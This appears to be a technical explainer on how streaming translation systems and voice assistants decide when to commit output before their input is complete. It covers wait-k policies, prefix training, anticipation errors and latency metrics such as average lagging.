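# Committing to output before the input is complete in streaming AI systems

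## What it means to commit before the input is complete

Some AI systems have to produce output while their input is still arriving. A simultaneous translation system translates a speech as the speaker talks. A voice assistant answers a caller who may not have finished, and an agent working for that caller can search, book or pay after hearing only half a sentence. Each of these systems can wait for more input, which adds delay, or act on what it has received, which risks a mistake. Machine translation researchers have worked on that choice since the 2000s and developed most of the methods for making it.

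A caller tells a voice assistant, "Book a table for Friday at seven... no, Saturday." The whole request lasts about three seconds. *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) puts ordinary speech at about 0.3 seconds a word. The times below use that rate and leave out the pause before "no".

| Heard so far | Time | What the assistant could already do | What "Saturday" does to that work |
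|---|---|---|---|
| Book a table | 0.9 s | Load the restaurant booking tool | Nothing, the work stays useful |
| ... for Friday | 1.5 s | Look up Friday's free tables, show "Friday" on a screen | Wastes the search, forces a change on the screen |
| ... at seven | 2.1 s | Say "Friday at seven, done" and send the booking | Forces a spoken correction and a cancellation |
| ... no | 2.4 s | Stop talking and hold everything | Settles what the caller meant to change |
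| ... Saturday | 2.7 s | Book Saturday at seven | |

The request is grammatical and complete up to "seven", and a person answering the phone would already be writing it down. The word "no" shows only that something is wrong, which could be the day, the hour or the whole plan. "Saturday" corrects the day, but the caller never repeats the hour, so the assistant has to keep "at seven" from the version the caller has just dropped.

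Current systems do fail on requests like this one. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues recorded twelve people making 100 spoken requests, 21 of which included a change of mind partway through, such as a flight to New York that becomes a flight to Boston. They tested six voice systems, which carried out the requests with simulated tools. A system passed a request only if it called exactly the right tools with exactly the right details. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, passed 58.8% of the self-corrected requests, close to its 60% overall. The weakest passed 17.6%, compared with 45% overall. With so few self-corrected requests, a single failure changes a system's score on them by about five points, so the ranking is less certain than the general result.

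### Reading, writing and committing

The *source prefix* is the part of the input that has arrived so far. After "Friday", the caller's prefix is five words long. *STACL* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines g(t) as the number of source words a system has read when it chooses its t-th output word. An assistant that starts its reply right after "Friday" has g(1) = 5. The value of g(t) never decreases as t increases, because it counts every word read so far. If a system always waits for the full sentence, g(t) equals the sentence's length at every t.

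The *policy* is the rule for deciding at each moment whether to keep listening. Gu and colleagues reduce its choices to two: READ takes in the next source word, and WRITE outputs the next translated word. Translating a sentence is then a sequence of READs and WRITEs, ordered by the policy. Doing all the READs first gives ordinary full-sentence translation. The best-known fixed ordering, wait-k, stays k words behind the speaker.

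A READ lasts as long as the speaker takes to say the next word, while a WRITE took the translation system of Gu and colleagues only milliseconds. On those figures, nearly all the delay is spent waiting for the speaker, and a faster computer would barely reduce it. This is not true of today's voice agents, which run much larger models and have to speak their answers aloud. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the fastest system needed 4.25 seconds to deliver its answer, even though the simulated tools replied instantly.

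*Commitment* is the point after which a piece of output can no longer be withdrawn before it affects the user or the world. Translation researchers often treat WRITE and commitment as one event. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon et al., 2026) defines WRITE as committing a partial translation. *Don't Until the Final Verb Wait* (Grissom, Boyd-Graber et al., 2014) describes a translator that cannot change words it has already written, and gives an example of an error this can cause. Given the German sentence "Er wurde gestern renoviert" ("It was renovated yesterday"), the system translated "Er", which can mean "he" or "it", as "He". It then guessed that the verb would be the German for "designed" and wrote "was designed". When the real verb arrived, only the end of the sentence was still open, and the output read "He was designed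 yesterday."

A voice assistant has more room than that because several steps lie between the model and the caller. *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (Papi, Polák and colleagues, 2025) divides simultaneous translation into six steps. In the fourth, the system generates a hypothesis and a policy picks the part to emit. In the last, the system presents that part to the user, either permanently, word by word, or as text it may later revise. For the caller's request, *computing* would be searching for Friday tables, *drafting* would be composing the sentence "Friday at seven is booked" without playing it, and *displaying* would be showing "Fri 7:00" on a phone screen.

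The assistant doesn't commit to anything by computing or drafting, as long as its search leaves no trace with the restaurant. It is less clear whether displaying text is a commitment. The assistant can replace the text at any time, but the replacement comes too late if the caller has already read the original and told a friend, and the assistant can't know whether this has happened.

In speech, the gap between producing output and committing to it is large enough to measure. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu et al., 2026) played the same recorded user to seven voice systems and had the user interrupt their replies. For three of the systems, GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live and Freeze-Omni, the interruption started once three seconds of reply audio had arrived. Audio arrives faster than it plays, so the interruption came only 0.4 to 0.8 seconds into the reply as played. More than two seconds of finished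 speech were in a buffer, unheard. If "Friday" is still in that buffer when the caller says "no", the assistant can delete it before the caller hears it.

### Why waiting is sometimes unavoidable

Word order can force a translator to wait even when the machine is fast and the speaker knows what to say. German puts the main verb at the end of many sentences. Grissom and colleagues give the example "ich bin mit dem Zug nach Ulm gefahren", word for word "I am with the train to Ulm traveled". English needs "traveled" right after "I", but in German it is the eighth and last word. At 0.3 seconds a word, a translator who has said "I" has to wait about two seconds to hear the verb.

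A system that does not wait for the verb has poor alternatives. It can translate in the order of the source, which turns the German for "He went to the store" into "He to the store went". Or it can guess the verb, which is a form of *anticipation*, meaning that it produces output before the input that supports it has arrived.

Translating English into Japanese poses the same problem in reverse. In "I met the man who was wearing a red hat", the verb comes second in English but last in Japanese, so a translator has to hold "met" until the description of the man ends. Hikari, the system that Koshkin and colleagues trained, stayed silent for nearly two seconds during such a description, then produced the Japanese in a burst after "hat" arrived. The delay comes from the difference in word order between the two languages.

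German grammar usually signals that a verb is still to come, and a system waiting for the verb has to wait only until the end of the sentence. But a caller who says "Book a table for Friday at seven" gives no sign that a correction might follow. A system waiting for a possible change of mind has no natural point at which to stop, since the caller could ring back an hour later.

Human interpreters cope by starting early, using short, simple sentences, leaving out what matters least and anticipating what the speaker will say next (Sperber, de Seyssel et al., 2025, *Toward Machine Interpreting*). On average, they lag two to five seconds behind the speaker. A 2019 study of 157 speakers, listed in *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text* (Yang, Li and Lei, 2025), found a lag of about three seconds. Measured in words, the lag is usually five to ten, according to *Defining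 maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools* (2022).

In the restaurant request, an interpreter three seconds behind the caller would hear "no, Saturday" before having to say "Friday", unless the caller paused for unusually long. A voice assistant can seldom wait three seconds, because people in conversation expect a reply to begin in under a second.

### Three kinds of output

How much a wrong guess costs depends on where the output goes.

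Text on a screen is the easiest output to correct. A captioning system can show "Friday", then replace it with "Saturday" when the speaker corrects the day. Revisions distract the reader a little, and frequent ones can be confusing, but the final version doesn't contain the error.

A voice assistant can correct what it has said but cannot erase it. If it says "Friday at seven" and then adds "sorry, Saturday", the caller has heard both days and has to work out which one is right. The correction also takes time that the assistant could have used to say something else. Sperber and colleagues make the same point about live interpreting, whose immediacy makes it useful but also limits how much the interpreter can correct.

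Actions vary far more in how much harm a mistake can do. The simulated tools in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* include a flight search and an order lookup, which change nothing, and functions that book a ticket or switch the account that pays a customer's bills. The pass rate counts a wrong search and a wrong booking as the same failure, which is a sensible way to measure accuracy but a poor measure of harm. If a system books a restaurant table for Friday instead of Saturday, the restaurant will normally cancel the Friday table, but the Saturday table may have gone to someone else in the meantime. A payment or a sent message may be impossible to undo.

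One request can involve all three kinds, and a designer can release them at different times. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system whose front end says a short holding phrase, such as "Let me pull that up", before the back end runs any tool. The caller gets a quick answer that doesn't name a day. The front end keeps listening while it talks, so the tool call can usually still use the complete request. Other systems call tools before the user has stopped speaking.

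### The parts of a speaking system

Language models read and write *tokens*, which in text are words or pieces of words. Many voice models turn sound into tokens too. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026), the encoder of the voice model Moshi cuts sound into 80-millisecond frames of eight tokens each, or 100 tokens a second. If a caller pauses for half a second before saying "no", a model working at that rate processes six frames during the pause and could start talking in any of them.

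In the older design, called a *cascade*, a speech recognizer turns the sound into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesizer reads it out. According to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), most practical voice systems still work this way, largely because engineers can replace one part without changing the others. The stages run one after another, so their delays add up. The cascade that Lin and colleagues tested was the slowest of their six systems, at 10.12 seconds. Errors also add up. If the speech recognizer mistakenly outputs "Sunday", the language model has no recording to check it against.

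Early cascades also relied on silence to tell when a user had finished, with a typical threshold of about 300 milliseconds, according to Lu and colleagues. With that threshold, a caller who pauses for half a second after "seven" gets an answer about Friday.

A *full-duplex model* listens and speaks at the same time, as GPT-Live and Gemini Live do. Only a system that keeps listening while it speaks can catch a user saying "no, Saturday" in the middle of its sentence about Friday. Lu and colleagues rightly complain that developers use the term for quite different abilities. A cascade can also be full-duplex, as in *DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026), which passes speech through the chain in small chunks instead of whole utterances.

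Translation research also needs a measure of quality, and one of the most common, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation*, is *BLEU*. It measures how far a system's output overlaps with one or more reference translations. In the usual version, p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. The score is their geometric mean, multiplied by a penalty BP that falls below 1 when the output is too short:

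BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Researchers usually report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. If the reference is "I traveled by train to Ulm", the output "I went by train to Ulm" means the same but scores only about 54, because the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. The output "I traveled by train to Bonn" names the wrong city but scores about 76, because an error in the last word breaks fewer of the longer runs. These distortions partly even out over thousands of sentences, so BLEU is a fair way to compare two versions of one system on one test set, but it is a poor way to check whether a single critical word, such as a day of the week, is correct.

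The number of references also affects scores, because more references give the output more chances to match. Ma and colleagues had four references per sentence for Chinese-to-English translation but only one for English-to-Chinese, so their scores in the two directions can't be compared.

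## Waiting a fixed number of words: wait-k and learned anticipation

The simplest way to decide when to write is to fix the schedule in advance. A wait-k system reads k words, writes one, and then writes one more for each new word that arrives, whatever the words are. Ma and colleagues introduced the policy in 2018, and *Simultaneous Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) applies it to video of signing, cut into 160-millisecond units.

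The schedule takes one line of code. The harder part was training a model that could translate decently while following it.

### The prefix-to-prefix framework

An ordinary translation model chooses each output word on the basis of the whole source sentence and the words it has already written. Ma and colleagues cut the first of these down to the source prefix. Write x for the source sentence, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the words of the translation, and g(t), as before, for the number of source words read by step t. The probability of a translation is then a product with one factor per output word:

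p(y | x) = p(y₁ | first g(1) words of x) · p(y₂ | first g(2) words of x, y₁) · p(y₃ | first g(3) words of x, y₁, y₂) · ...

Any policy fits this formula, because a policy only has to supply g. If g(t) is always zero, the system writes without any source at all. Wait-k is the case

g(t) = min(k + t − 1, length of x)

With k = 3, the system writes its first word after three source words, its second after four, and so on. When the source ends, it writes the rest of the translation without pausing.

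The caller from the restaurant example says, "Book a table for Friday at seven, no, Saturday." Suppose a translator renders these nine words one for one. At k = 3, it writes its fifth word, the one for "Friday", after reading seven words, so it commits just before the caller says "no". At k = 5, it reads all nine words before writing the fifth. The larger k avoids the mistake here only because "Saturday" comes no more than four words after "Friday".

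A fixed schedule also assumes that both languages need the same number of words. English translations of Chinese run to about 1.25 words per Chinese word, so a plain wait-3 system still has eight words to write when a 20-word Chinese sentence ends. Ma and colleagues add a "catch-up" rule, under which the system writes five English words for every four Chinese ones. When the source is longer than the translation, the translation can finish before the speaker does, so the speaker's last words cannot affect it. Zhang, Guo and Feng (2022), in *Wait-info Policy*, counted how often a German-to-English wait-k system without catch-up finished early: 29.88% of translations at k = 1, 22.68% at k = 3 and 3.23% at k = 9.

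### How "met" comes before the verb

The best-known example from Ma and colleagues is a Chinese sentence about George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin. Word for word it reads "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet", with the verb at the very end. Their wait-2 model translated it like this:

| Newest Chinese word | Words read | English word written |
|---|---|---|
| president | 2 | pres. |
| in | 3 | bush |
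| Moscow | 4 | met |
| with | 5 | with |
| Putin | 6 | putin |
| meet | 7 | in |
| (sentence over) | 7 | moscow |

The model wrote "met" after reading the fourth Chinese word, three words before the verb. A translator that did not predict the verb would have had to wait after "pres. bush" until the sentence ended.

The model learns to do this in training. Ma and colleagues hid everything beyond the first g(t) source words and scored the model on the next word of a human translation. To score well on this sentence, it had to give "met" a high probability after seeing only "Bush president in Moscow". It could learn to do so because the training data held many Chinese sentences that open with "X in Y" and whose English versions open with "X met". The guess is *implicit* because the model learns to go from certain openings to certain English words without writing out a predicted Chinese verb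 or being given labels that mark a verb as missing.

Ma and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, *test-time wait-k*, which takes a model already trained on full sentences and runs it on the wait-k schedule. On the Bush sentence it produced nonsense. In training, the model always had the whole sentence, including the verb, so it never had to choose a word without the verb.

### What prefix training was worth

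These are their BLEU scores for Chinese to English on the development set, using four reference translations. The last row gives the best result from any model they tried at that k, with the training k in brackets.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on full sentences | 21.8 | 30.2 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 |
| Trained for the same k | 34.1 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
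| Best model | 34.7 (3) | 37.0 (7) | 39.4 (7) | 40.1 (9) | 41.0 (9) | 43.2 |

Prefix training helped most when the system had seen the least input, adding 12.3 points at k = 1 but only 1.1 at k = 9. It also specialized the model to its k, so the one trained for k = 1 dropped to 15.4 when run on full sentences. Training with a slightly larger k than the one used for translation often helped. Later researchers avoided choosing a k by drawing one at random for each batch of training sentences, which gives a single model that works at every lag. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2023) report in *Adaptive Policy with Wait-k Model for Simultaneous Translation* that such a model does about as well as separate models trained for each lag.

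These figures come from small models trained on two million sentence pairs, and today's systems translate far better at any lag. Researchers, mostly in speech translation, have since disputed whether prefix training is needed at all.

In *Does Simultaneous Speech Translation need Simultaneous Models?* (2022), Papi, Gaido and colleagues trained one model on complete English recordings, ran it with wait-k, and compared it with models trained for k from 3 to 11. The single model matched or beat the others into both German and Spanish. When every word was assumed to last equally long, it scored 1 to 7 BLEU points higher into German. It also needed one training run instead of ten. Charles University's entry to a 2026 translation competition, described in *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, still reuses a model built for complete recordings, on the grounds that special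 training is expensive.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The speech systems ran 1.7 to 3.5 seconds behind the speaker, and the gap Ma and colleagues found was already small with that much context. Translating from English to German also requires little guessing, because the verb tends to come later in German. But neither point explains why the full-sentence model did better, and the speech result is still good evidence that prefix training is not always worthwhile.

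Hoang, Axelrod and Post (2026), in *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation*, ran wait-k on Qwen3-8B, an open large language model with eight billion parameters. They scored translations with COMET, a neural network whose ratings they report out of 100, and averaged the scores over a range of lags. Without special training, the model invented content at low k and averaged 47.9 from English into German. Training on prefixes raised the average to 65.0, and also training the model to continue a partial translation raised it to 74.8. For translation into Japanese and Chinese, the gains were under two points. In every case, wait-k still scored lower than a rule that writes only when the model is confident enough, one of the content-based policies discussed later.

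### Counting the guesses

To say how often a system guesses, one needs to know which source word each output word translates. Researchers get this from a *word aligner*, a program that links the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Simultaneous Translation with Pseudo References*, define anticipation on that basis. The t-th output word is anticipated under wait-k if the aligner links it to source word number s and

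s ≥ t + k

In other words, the system has not yet read the source word when it writes the translation. "Met" is output word 3 and translates source word 7. At k = 2 it is a guess, because 7 ≥ 3 + 2. It is a guess for every k up to 4, but not at k = 5. The *anticipation rate* is the share of output words that meet the condition.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the rate for pairs of sentences and human translations, which shows how much a wait-k system would have to guess to reproduce the human version:

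| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 30.4% | 15.2% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Chinese to English | 25.4% | 12.0% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| English to Vietnamese | 17.3% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Actual systems anticipate less than this, probably because they stay closer to the word order of the source. Ma and colleagues had bilingual speakers check 100 translations in each of four language directions and mark each anticipated word right or wrong.

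| | Words guessed, k = 3 | Guesses right | Words guessed, k = 7 | Guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 2.5% | 55.4% | 0.6% | 66.7% |
| German to English | 4.5% | 26.0% | 0.6% | 60.0% |
| English to Chinese | 5.8% | 18.6% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| English to German | 1.4% | 10.7% | 0.0% | no guesses |

Learned guesses are less reliable than the Bush example might suggest. At k = 3, they were right a little over half the time in the best translation direction and about a fifth of the time from English into Chinese. The k = 7 figures are based on very few words. Learned guessing still raised the overall score, because the alternative at a short lag was worse.

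Anticipation measures only the risk that comes from word order. If a wait-3 system translates "Friday" and the caller then says "no, Saturday", the output is wrong, but the anticipation rate is zero because "Friday" had arrived before the system translated it. These tables therefore don't measure the risk that a speaker changes their mind.

### When the sentence ends differently

Ma and colleagues also tested their model on a sentence designed to make it anticipate wrongly. They started with a news item whose Chinese reads, word for word, "US authorities to Saudi reporter missing a case feel concern". The wait-3 model wrote "the US authorities are very concerned about the Saudi reporter's missing case", choosing "concerned" two words before the Chinese for "concern" arrived, probably because of the word "missing". When they changed the last word of the source to "dissatisfied", the model's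 output stayed the same. A wait-5 model wrote "have expressed dissatisfaction", since at that lag the final word arrives just before the model has to translate it.

The wrong translation is fluent and plausible, so a listener would have no reason to suspect it. Learned guesses have this weakness because they reflect what usually follows a similar opening, and when the system writes its guess, the input looks the same whether the sentence will end in an ordinary or a surprising way.

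Sometimes grammar forces the model to guess. One English sentence in Ma and colleagues' data describes a fire as the largest in the medical system "since the founding of new China", with the time phrase last. Chinese puts that phrase near the front, so the wait-3 model had to write a time phrase before it had read one. It wrote "in recent years", which changed the period from everything since 1949 to the last few years. Ma and colleagues accept that no fixed k of reasonable size helps here.

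Zhang and colleagues give a German example at k = 5, counted in word pieces. In the source sentence, Graham Abbott underwent surgery in March 2012, and "Operation" is the last German word. The system wrote that he "was educated in March 2012".

### Where the bad habits come from

Part of the problem is the training data. Human translators who can see the whole sentence reorder it freely, so a model trained to match their translations from a short prefix has to learn to guess words it hasn't received yet. Chen and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence with the word order "Clinton's last stop is Ukraine", whose reference translation is "Ukraine will be Clinton's last stop". A wait-1 model trained on this pair learns to write "Ukraine" after receiving only "Clinton".

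They also found the effect in actual output. A wait-3 model translated a Chinese sentence meaning that an operation was a complete success after 295 minutes as "the two countries had a complete success in the operation after 295 minutes", though the source mentions no countries. Many of the model's training references began with the subject and moved an opening time phrase to the end, so the model supplied a subject, and "the two countries" is a common one in news text.

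To fix this, they rewrote the references. They translated the training data with a full-sentence model running on the wait-k schedule, which gives translations closer to the source order. They kept the 40% that best matched the human versions and added them to the original references. BLEU rose from 29.71 to 32.34 at k = 1 and from 32.07 to 34.28 at k = 3. *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Tailored Reference* (2023) reports that rewritten references reduce invented words even in systems that decide for themselves when to write.

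*On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how often wait-k models invent words. It counts an output word as invented if the aligner cannot link it to any source word read so far. From German to English, the rate was 31.28% at k = 1, 22.57% at k = 3 and 15.21% at k = 9. Full-sentence translation scored 11.50% on the same measure, so much of the count must be alignment errors and small words with no counterpart. A correctly anticipated "met" also counts as invented, because the model has not yet read the source verb. The rise from 11.5% to 31% is more informative than either figure alone.

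To find the cause, they also blocked one word at a time from the model's input and measured whether each new output word depended more on the source or on the translation so far. Invented words depended more on the translation so far. With little source to work from, the model continues its own sentence in whatever way sounds natural. It also gave invented words a lower average probability, 0.40 against 0.61 for other words at k = 1. Training it to rely less on its own earlier words cut the share of invented words only from 31.28% to 30.85% at k = 1, and from 15.21% to 13.84% at k = 9.

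### Training a model to hold back

More recent work still trains on prefixes but doesn't require the model to output a word at every step. Hoang and colleagues had the base model translate each English sentence in full and then every prefix of it. As the training target for each prefix, they kept only the opening words that agreed with the full translation. For example, "Does he playfully tease you?" becomes "Neckt er dich spielerisch?" in German. The model's translations of "Does", "Does he" and "Does he playfully" all started with the wrong verb, so the targets for those prefixes are empty. The target becomes "Neckt er" only once the prefix includes "tease". From these examples, the trained model learns that it is sometimes correct to output nothing.

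*Babelfish* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with sound. It uses a speech model to calculate how probable each token of a finished translation is after 320 milliseconds of audio, after 640, and so on to the end. A token goes into the training target once its probability reaches about 37% of what it would be with the complete recording, and never before the tokens that precede it. In one example, a token's probability rose from about 0.03% to 58% when one more chunk of audio arrived. The resulting system translates between English and Chinese about two seconds behind the speaker, and got the highest COMET score on 10 of 11 test sets against an open rival and four commercial services.

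This removes the forced guesses but not those based on the preceding text. Deng and colleagues point out that some words can be predicted from that text before the relevant audio arrives. These words pass the 37% test early, so the model still learns to write them early. If "concerned" nearly always follows a mention of a missing reporter, a model trained this way may well write it before the speaker says "dissatisfied" instead.

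### Writing the guesses down

An implicit guess cannot be inspected, because the model produces the same kind of output whether it is translating or guessing. The alternative is to predict the upcoming source words explicitly and translate the prediction. *Anticipating Future with Large Language Model for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (Ouyang, Hrinchuk and colleagues, 2025) makes the prediction with a general language model, which has been trained on far more text than any translation model. At each step, the method works as follows.

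1. The language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, receives the source prefix and writes ten different continuations of up to ten tokens.
2. A translation model trained on full sentences translates the prefix with each continuation attached, picking up after the words already written. This gives ten proposals for the next output word.
3. The method takes the most common proposal and divides its votes by ten. If the share reaches a set threshold, say 0.6, the system writes the word. Otherwise it reads another source word.

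For the prefix "companies that fail to adapt may find themselves", the language model predicted "left behind", "out of business" and "falling behind". Two of those lead to the same first Chinese character, so the system could write it without knowing which phrase was coming. When the continuations lead to different characters, no character gets enough votes to reach the threshold, and the system waits for more input. Wait-k cannot adjust its delay in this way.

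At a lag of about three words, the method beat the strongest earlier trained system by up to 5 BLEU points from English to Chinese and roughly matched it from German to English. Neither of its two models needed training for simultaneous use. Giving the language model the earlier sentences of the document cut the lag by another 0.5 to 1 word, because the ending of a phrase like "reduce the risk of" is much easier to predict when the talk has been about hearts.

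Lag measured in words leaves out computing time, which matters here. With the smallest translation model, a step took 72 milliseconds without the guessing and 1,067 with it. At 0.3 seconds a word, a speaker says three or four words in 1,067 milliseconds. Ouyang and colleagues found that four continuations of six tokens did nearly as well as ten continuations of ten tokens, and faster hardware also reduces the delay, but the method as tested could not have kept up with live speech.

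They then read through 100 English-to-Chinese translations by hand, comparing runs with and without the guessing. Some translations appear in more than one row.

| Effect of guessing | Share of translations | Change in COMET score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess, earlier output | 44% | +10.6 |
| Guess not correct but still useful as context, earlier output | 53% | +5.4 |
| Invented content avoided | 39% | +24.4 |
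| Invented content added | 28% | −7.0 |

Guessing helped on balance, but it put something false into more than a quarter of the translations. In one, the speaker announced a disturbance starting on the evening of September 27. After the word "September", the system's ten guessed continuations contained dates from the 3rd to the 22nd. Five of those dates began with the digit 1, and the system wrote the Chinese for "September 1". The system votes on one piece of output at a time, so guesses with different dates could apparently still count as votes for the same first digit.

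Voting does not solve the problem of the surprising ending either. Most of ten continuations of the sentence about the Saudi reporter would probably include a word like "concerned", so the system would write it. An earlier method, *Language Model is a Branch Predictor for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2023), can undo a wrong guess. It predicts only the next source word, translates on that basis, and withdraws the output if the real word is different. This works for text on a screen but not for speech.

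## Measuring how far behind the output is

The designer of a wait-k system chooses its lag, but researchers have to measure the lag of any other system. Much of this work uses written sentences with no audio, so there is no speech to time. Researchers usually count time in source words instead, using g(t), the number of source words the system has read when it writes output word t.

Three measures built on g(t) recur in the literature, and a small example is enough to compare them. A wait-3 system translates a ten-word sentence into ten words:

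| Output word t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words read, g(t) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| g(t) − (t − 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Three ways to score one sentence

*Consecutive wait* (CW), which Gu and colleagues used, is the average number of words the system takes in each time it stops to read. For a single output word it is g(t) − g(t − 1). For a sentence of n source words it is

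CW = n / (number of output words that the system read something new for)

The wait-3 system reads three words before its first output word, one before each of the next seven, and none before the last two. Its score is 10 / 8 = 1.25. Ma and colleagues objected that the score measures only the pauses between one word and the next. A system that falls nine words behind at the start and then reads one word at a time scores almost the same as a system that is one word behind throughout.

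*Average proportion* (AP), which Cho and Esipova introduced in 2016, is the share of the source that the system has read when it writes a word, averaged over all m output words:

AP = (g(1) + g(2) + ... + g(m)) / (n · m)

The middle row of the table adds up to 72, so AP = 72 / 100 = 0.72. *SimulEval* (2020), which describes a standard scoring toolkit, gives the same figure and adds that it drops to 0.52 when both sentences have 100 words, even though the system is still three words behind. A user also can't tell from a score of 0.52 how many words behind the system is. Half the scale goes almost unused, since even a wait-1 system never scores below 0.5 when the two sentences are equally long.

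*Average lagging* (AL), which Ma and colleagues proposed to fix both problems, compares the system with an imaginary translator who needs no source at all and keeps perfect pace with the speaker. Write r for the number of output words per source word, m / n, and τ for the first output word that the system writes with the whole source in hand. Then

AL = (1/τ) · the sum, for t from 1 to τ, of [ g(t) − (t − 1)/r ]

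In the example, r is 1, and τ is 8 because the tenth source word arrives just before the eighth output word. The eight differences are 3 − 0, 4 − 1, 5 − 2 and so on up to 10 − 7. Each equals 3, so their sum is 24 and AL = 24 / 8 = 3, which matches the three-word lag of a wait-3 system.

The same arithmetic on longer sentences shows what the change bought:

| | CW | AP | AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-3, 10 words | 1.25 | 0.72 | 3 |
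| Wait-3, 100 words | 1.02 | 0.52 | 3 |
| Wait-9, 100 words | 1.09 | 0.58 | 9 |

Judged by average proportion, the wait-9 system looks faster than the wait-3 system does on the short sentence, even though it lags three times as far behind.

Dividing by r matters when the translation is longer than the source. Suppose ten source words become thirteen output words, and a wait-1 system writes one word for each word it reads. When it writes its tenth word, it has read ten source words, but the imaginary translator would have needed only 9 / 1.3 = 6.9. The system is therefore 3.1 words behind, and its AL is about 2. The catch-up rule in wait-k removes this delay.

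### A loophole in average lagging

The cut-off at τ keeps the average from understating the delay. Without it, the last two words in the example would count as lags of 2 and 1, and the average would fall to 2.7. Those lags are small only because the clock used here stops when the speaker does.

Cherry and Foster (2019), in *Thinking Slow about Latency Evaluation for Simultaneous Machine Translation*, argued that the cut-off hides a deeper inconsistency. Average lagging treats writing as free while the speaker is talking and then simply stops counting. They built a system to exploit this. It translates five words into five, and it puts off reading the last source word for as long as it can:

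| | Words read before each output word | AL | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wait-4 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Late reader | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2.2 | 4 |

Both systems start at the same moment. The system that delays its last read writes three of its five words one source word sooner, an average gain of 0.6 words, but its AL falls by 1.8. Delaying the last read moves τ from the second output word to the fifth, and the extra words that now count have small lags because the system wrote them in one burst. A listener can't hear four words in an instant, and even on a screen a reader needs time to read them.

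The DAL column is Cherry and Foster's own measure, *differentiable average lagging*. It charges every output word a minimum writing time of 1/r source words. They first adjust the clock, starting from g′(1) = g(1):

g′(t) = the larger of g(t) and g′(t − 1) + 1/r

and then average over all the output words, with no cut-off:

DAL = (1/m) · the sum, for t from 1 to m, of [ g′(t) − (t − 1)/r ]

For both systems, g′ is 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and every lag is 4, so the trick does not improve the score. On the ten-word example, DAL is 3, the same as AL.

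DAL is also meant for use in training, which is why its name includes "differentiable". Training adjusts a model in small steps to improve a score, so the score must change smoothly, but the cut-off τ in AL jumps between whole numbers. DAL removes the cut-off, so a model can learn to reduce its own lag. *Monotonic Infinite Lookback Attention for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2019) describes a system that does this and chooses when to write. When Cherry and Foster compared that system with wait-k using both measures, AL gave it a more favorable result than DAL did. They suspect that AL favors any system with a flexible schedule, which is a problem because AL is the measure people most often use to compare such systems with wait-k.

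DAL has its own oddity, which is that a system can never make up lost time. Cherry and Foster give the example of a wait-1 system that turns six source words into three. Its lags under AL are 1, 0 and −1, which average to zero, while its lag under DAL stays at 1. They say it is debatable which measure is better. DAL has the better case here, if only because the listener had to wait for the first word and AL's average of zero doesn't reflect that.

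Another weakness of average lagging is that it rewards a system for writing too much when researchers take r from the length of a reference translation. Suppose the source and the reference each have ten words, and a system writes two words for every word it reads. Its AL is −3.7, as if it were almost four words ahead of the speaker. *Length-adaptive average lagging* (LAAL) uses the output length instead of the reference length whenever the output is longer, which gives the same system a score of 0.8.

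### From words to seconds

For recorded speech, researchers replace g(t) with the number of seconds of audio the system has received when it writes word t, and the same formulas apply. Lag in words and lag in seconds can differ a great deal. At 0.3 seconds a word, a three-word lag is 0.9 seconds. If the restaurant caller says "Book a table for Friday at seven" and then pauses for two seconds, a wait-3 translator has written five words and cannot write the sixth until the caller speaks again. Its lag is still three words, but the listener has waited two seconds.

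Papi and colleagues, in their survey of 110 papers, distinguish *computationally unaware* latency, which assumes that the model works instantly and so gives the best case, from *computationally aware* latency, which adds the time the model takes. The aware figure is closer to what a user experiences, but it depends on the hardware. *Shiftable Context* (2023), for instance, reports delays measured on a single V100 graphics card, and a faster card would shorten them without any change to the policy.

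If the system can revise its output, researchers also have to decide when a word counts as output. *Language Model is a Branch Predictor for Simultaneous Machine Translation* counts a word once it and everything before it have stopped changing, and scores withdrawn words separately.

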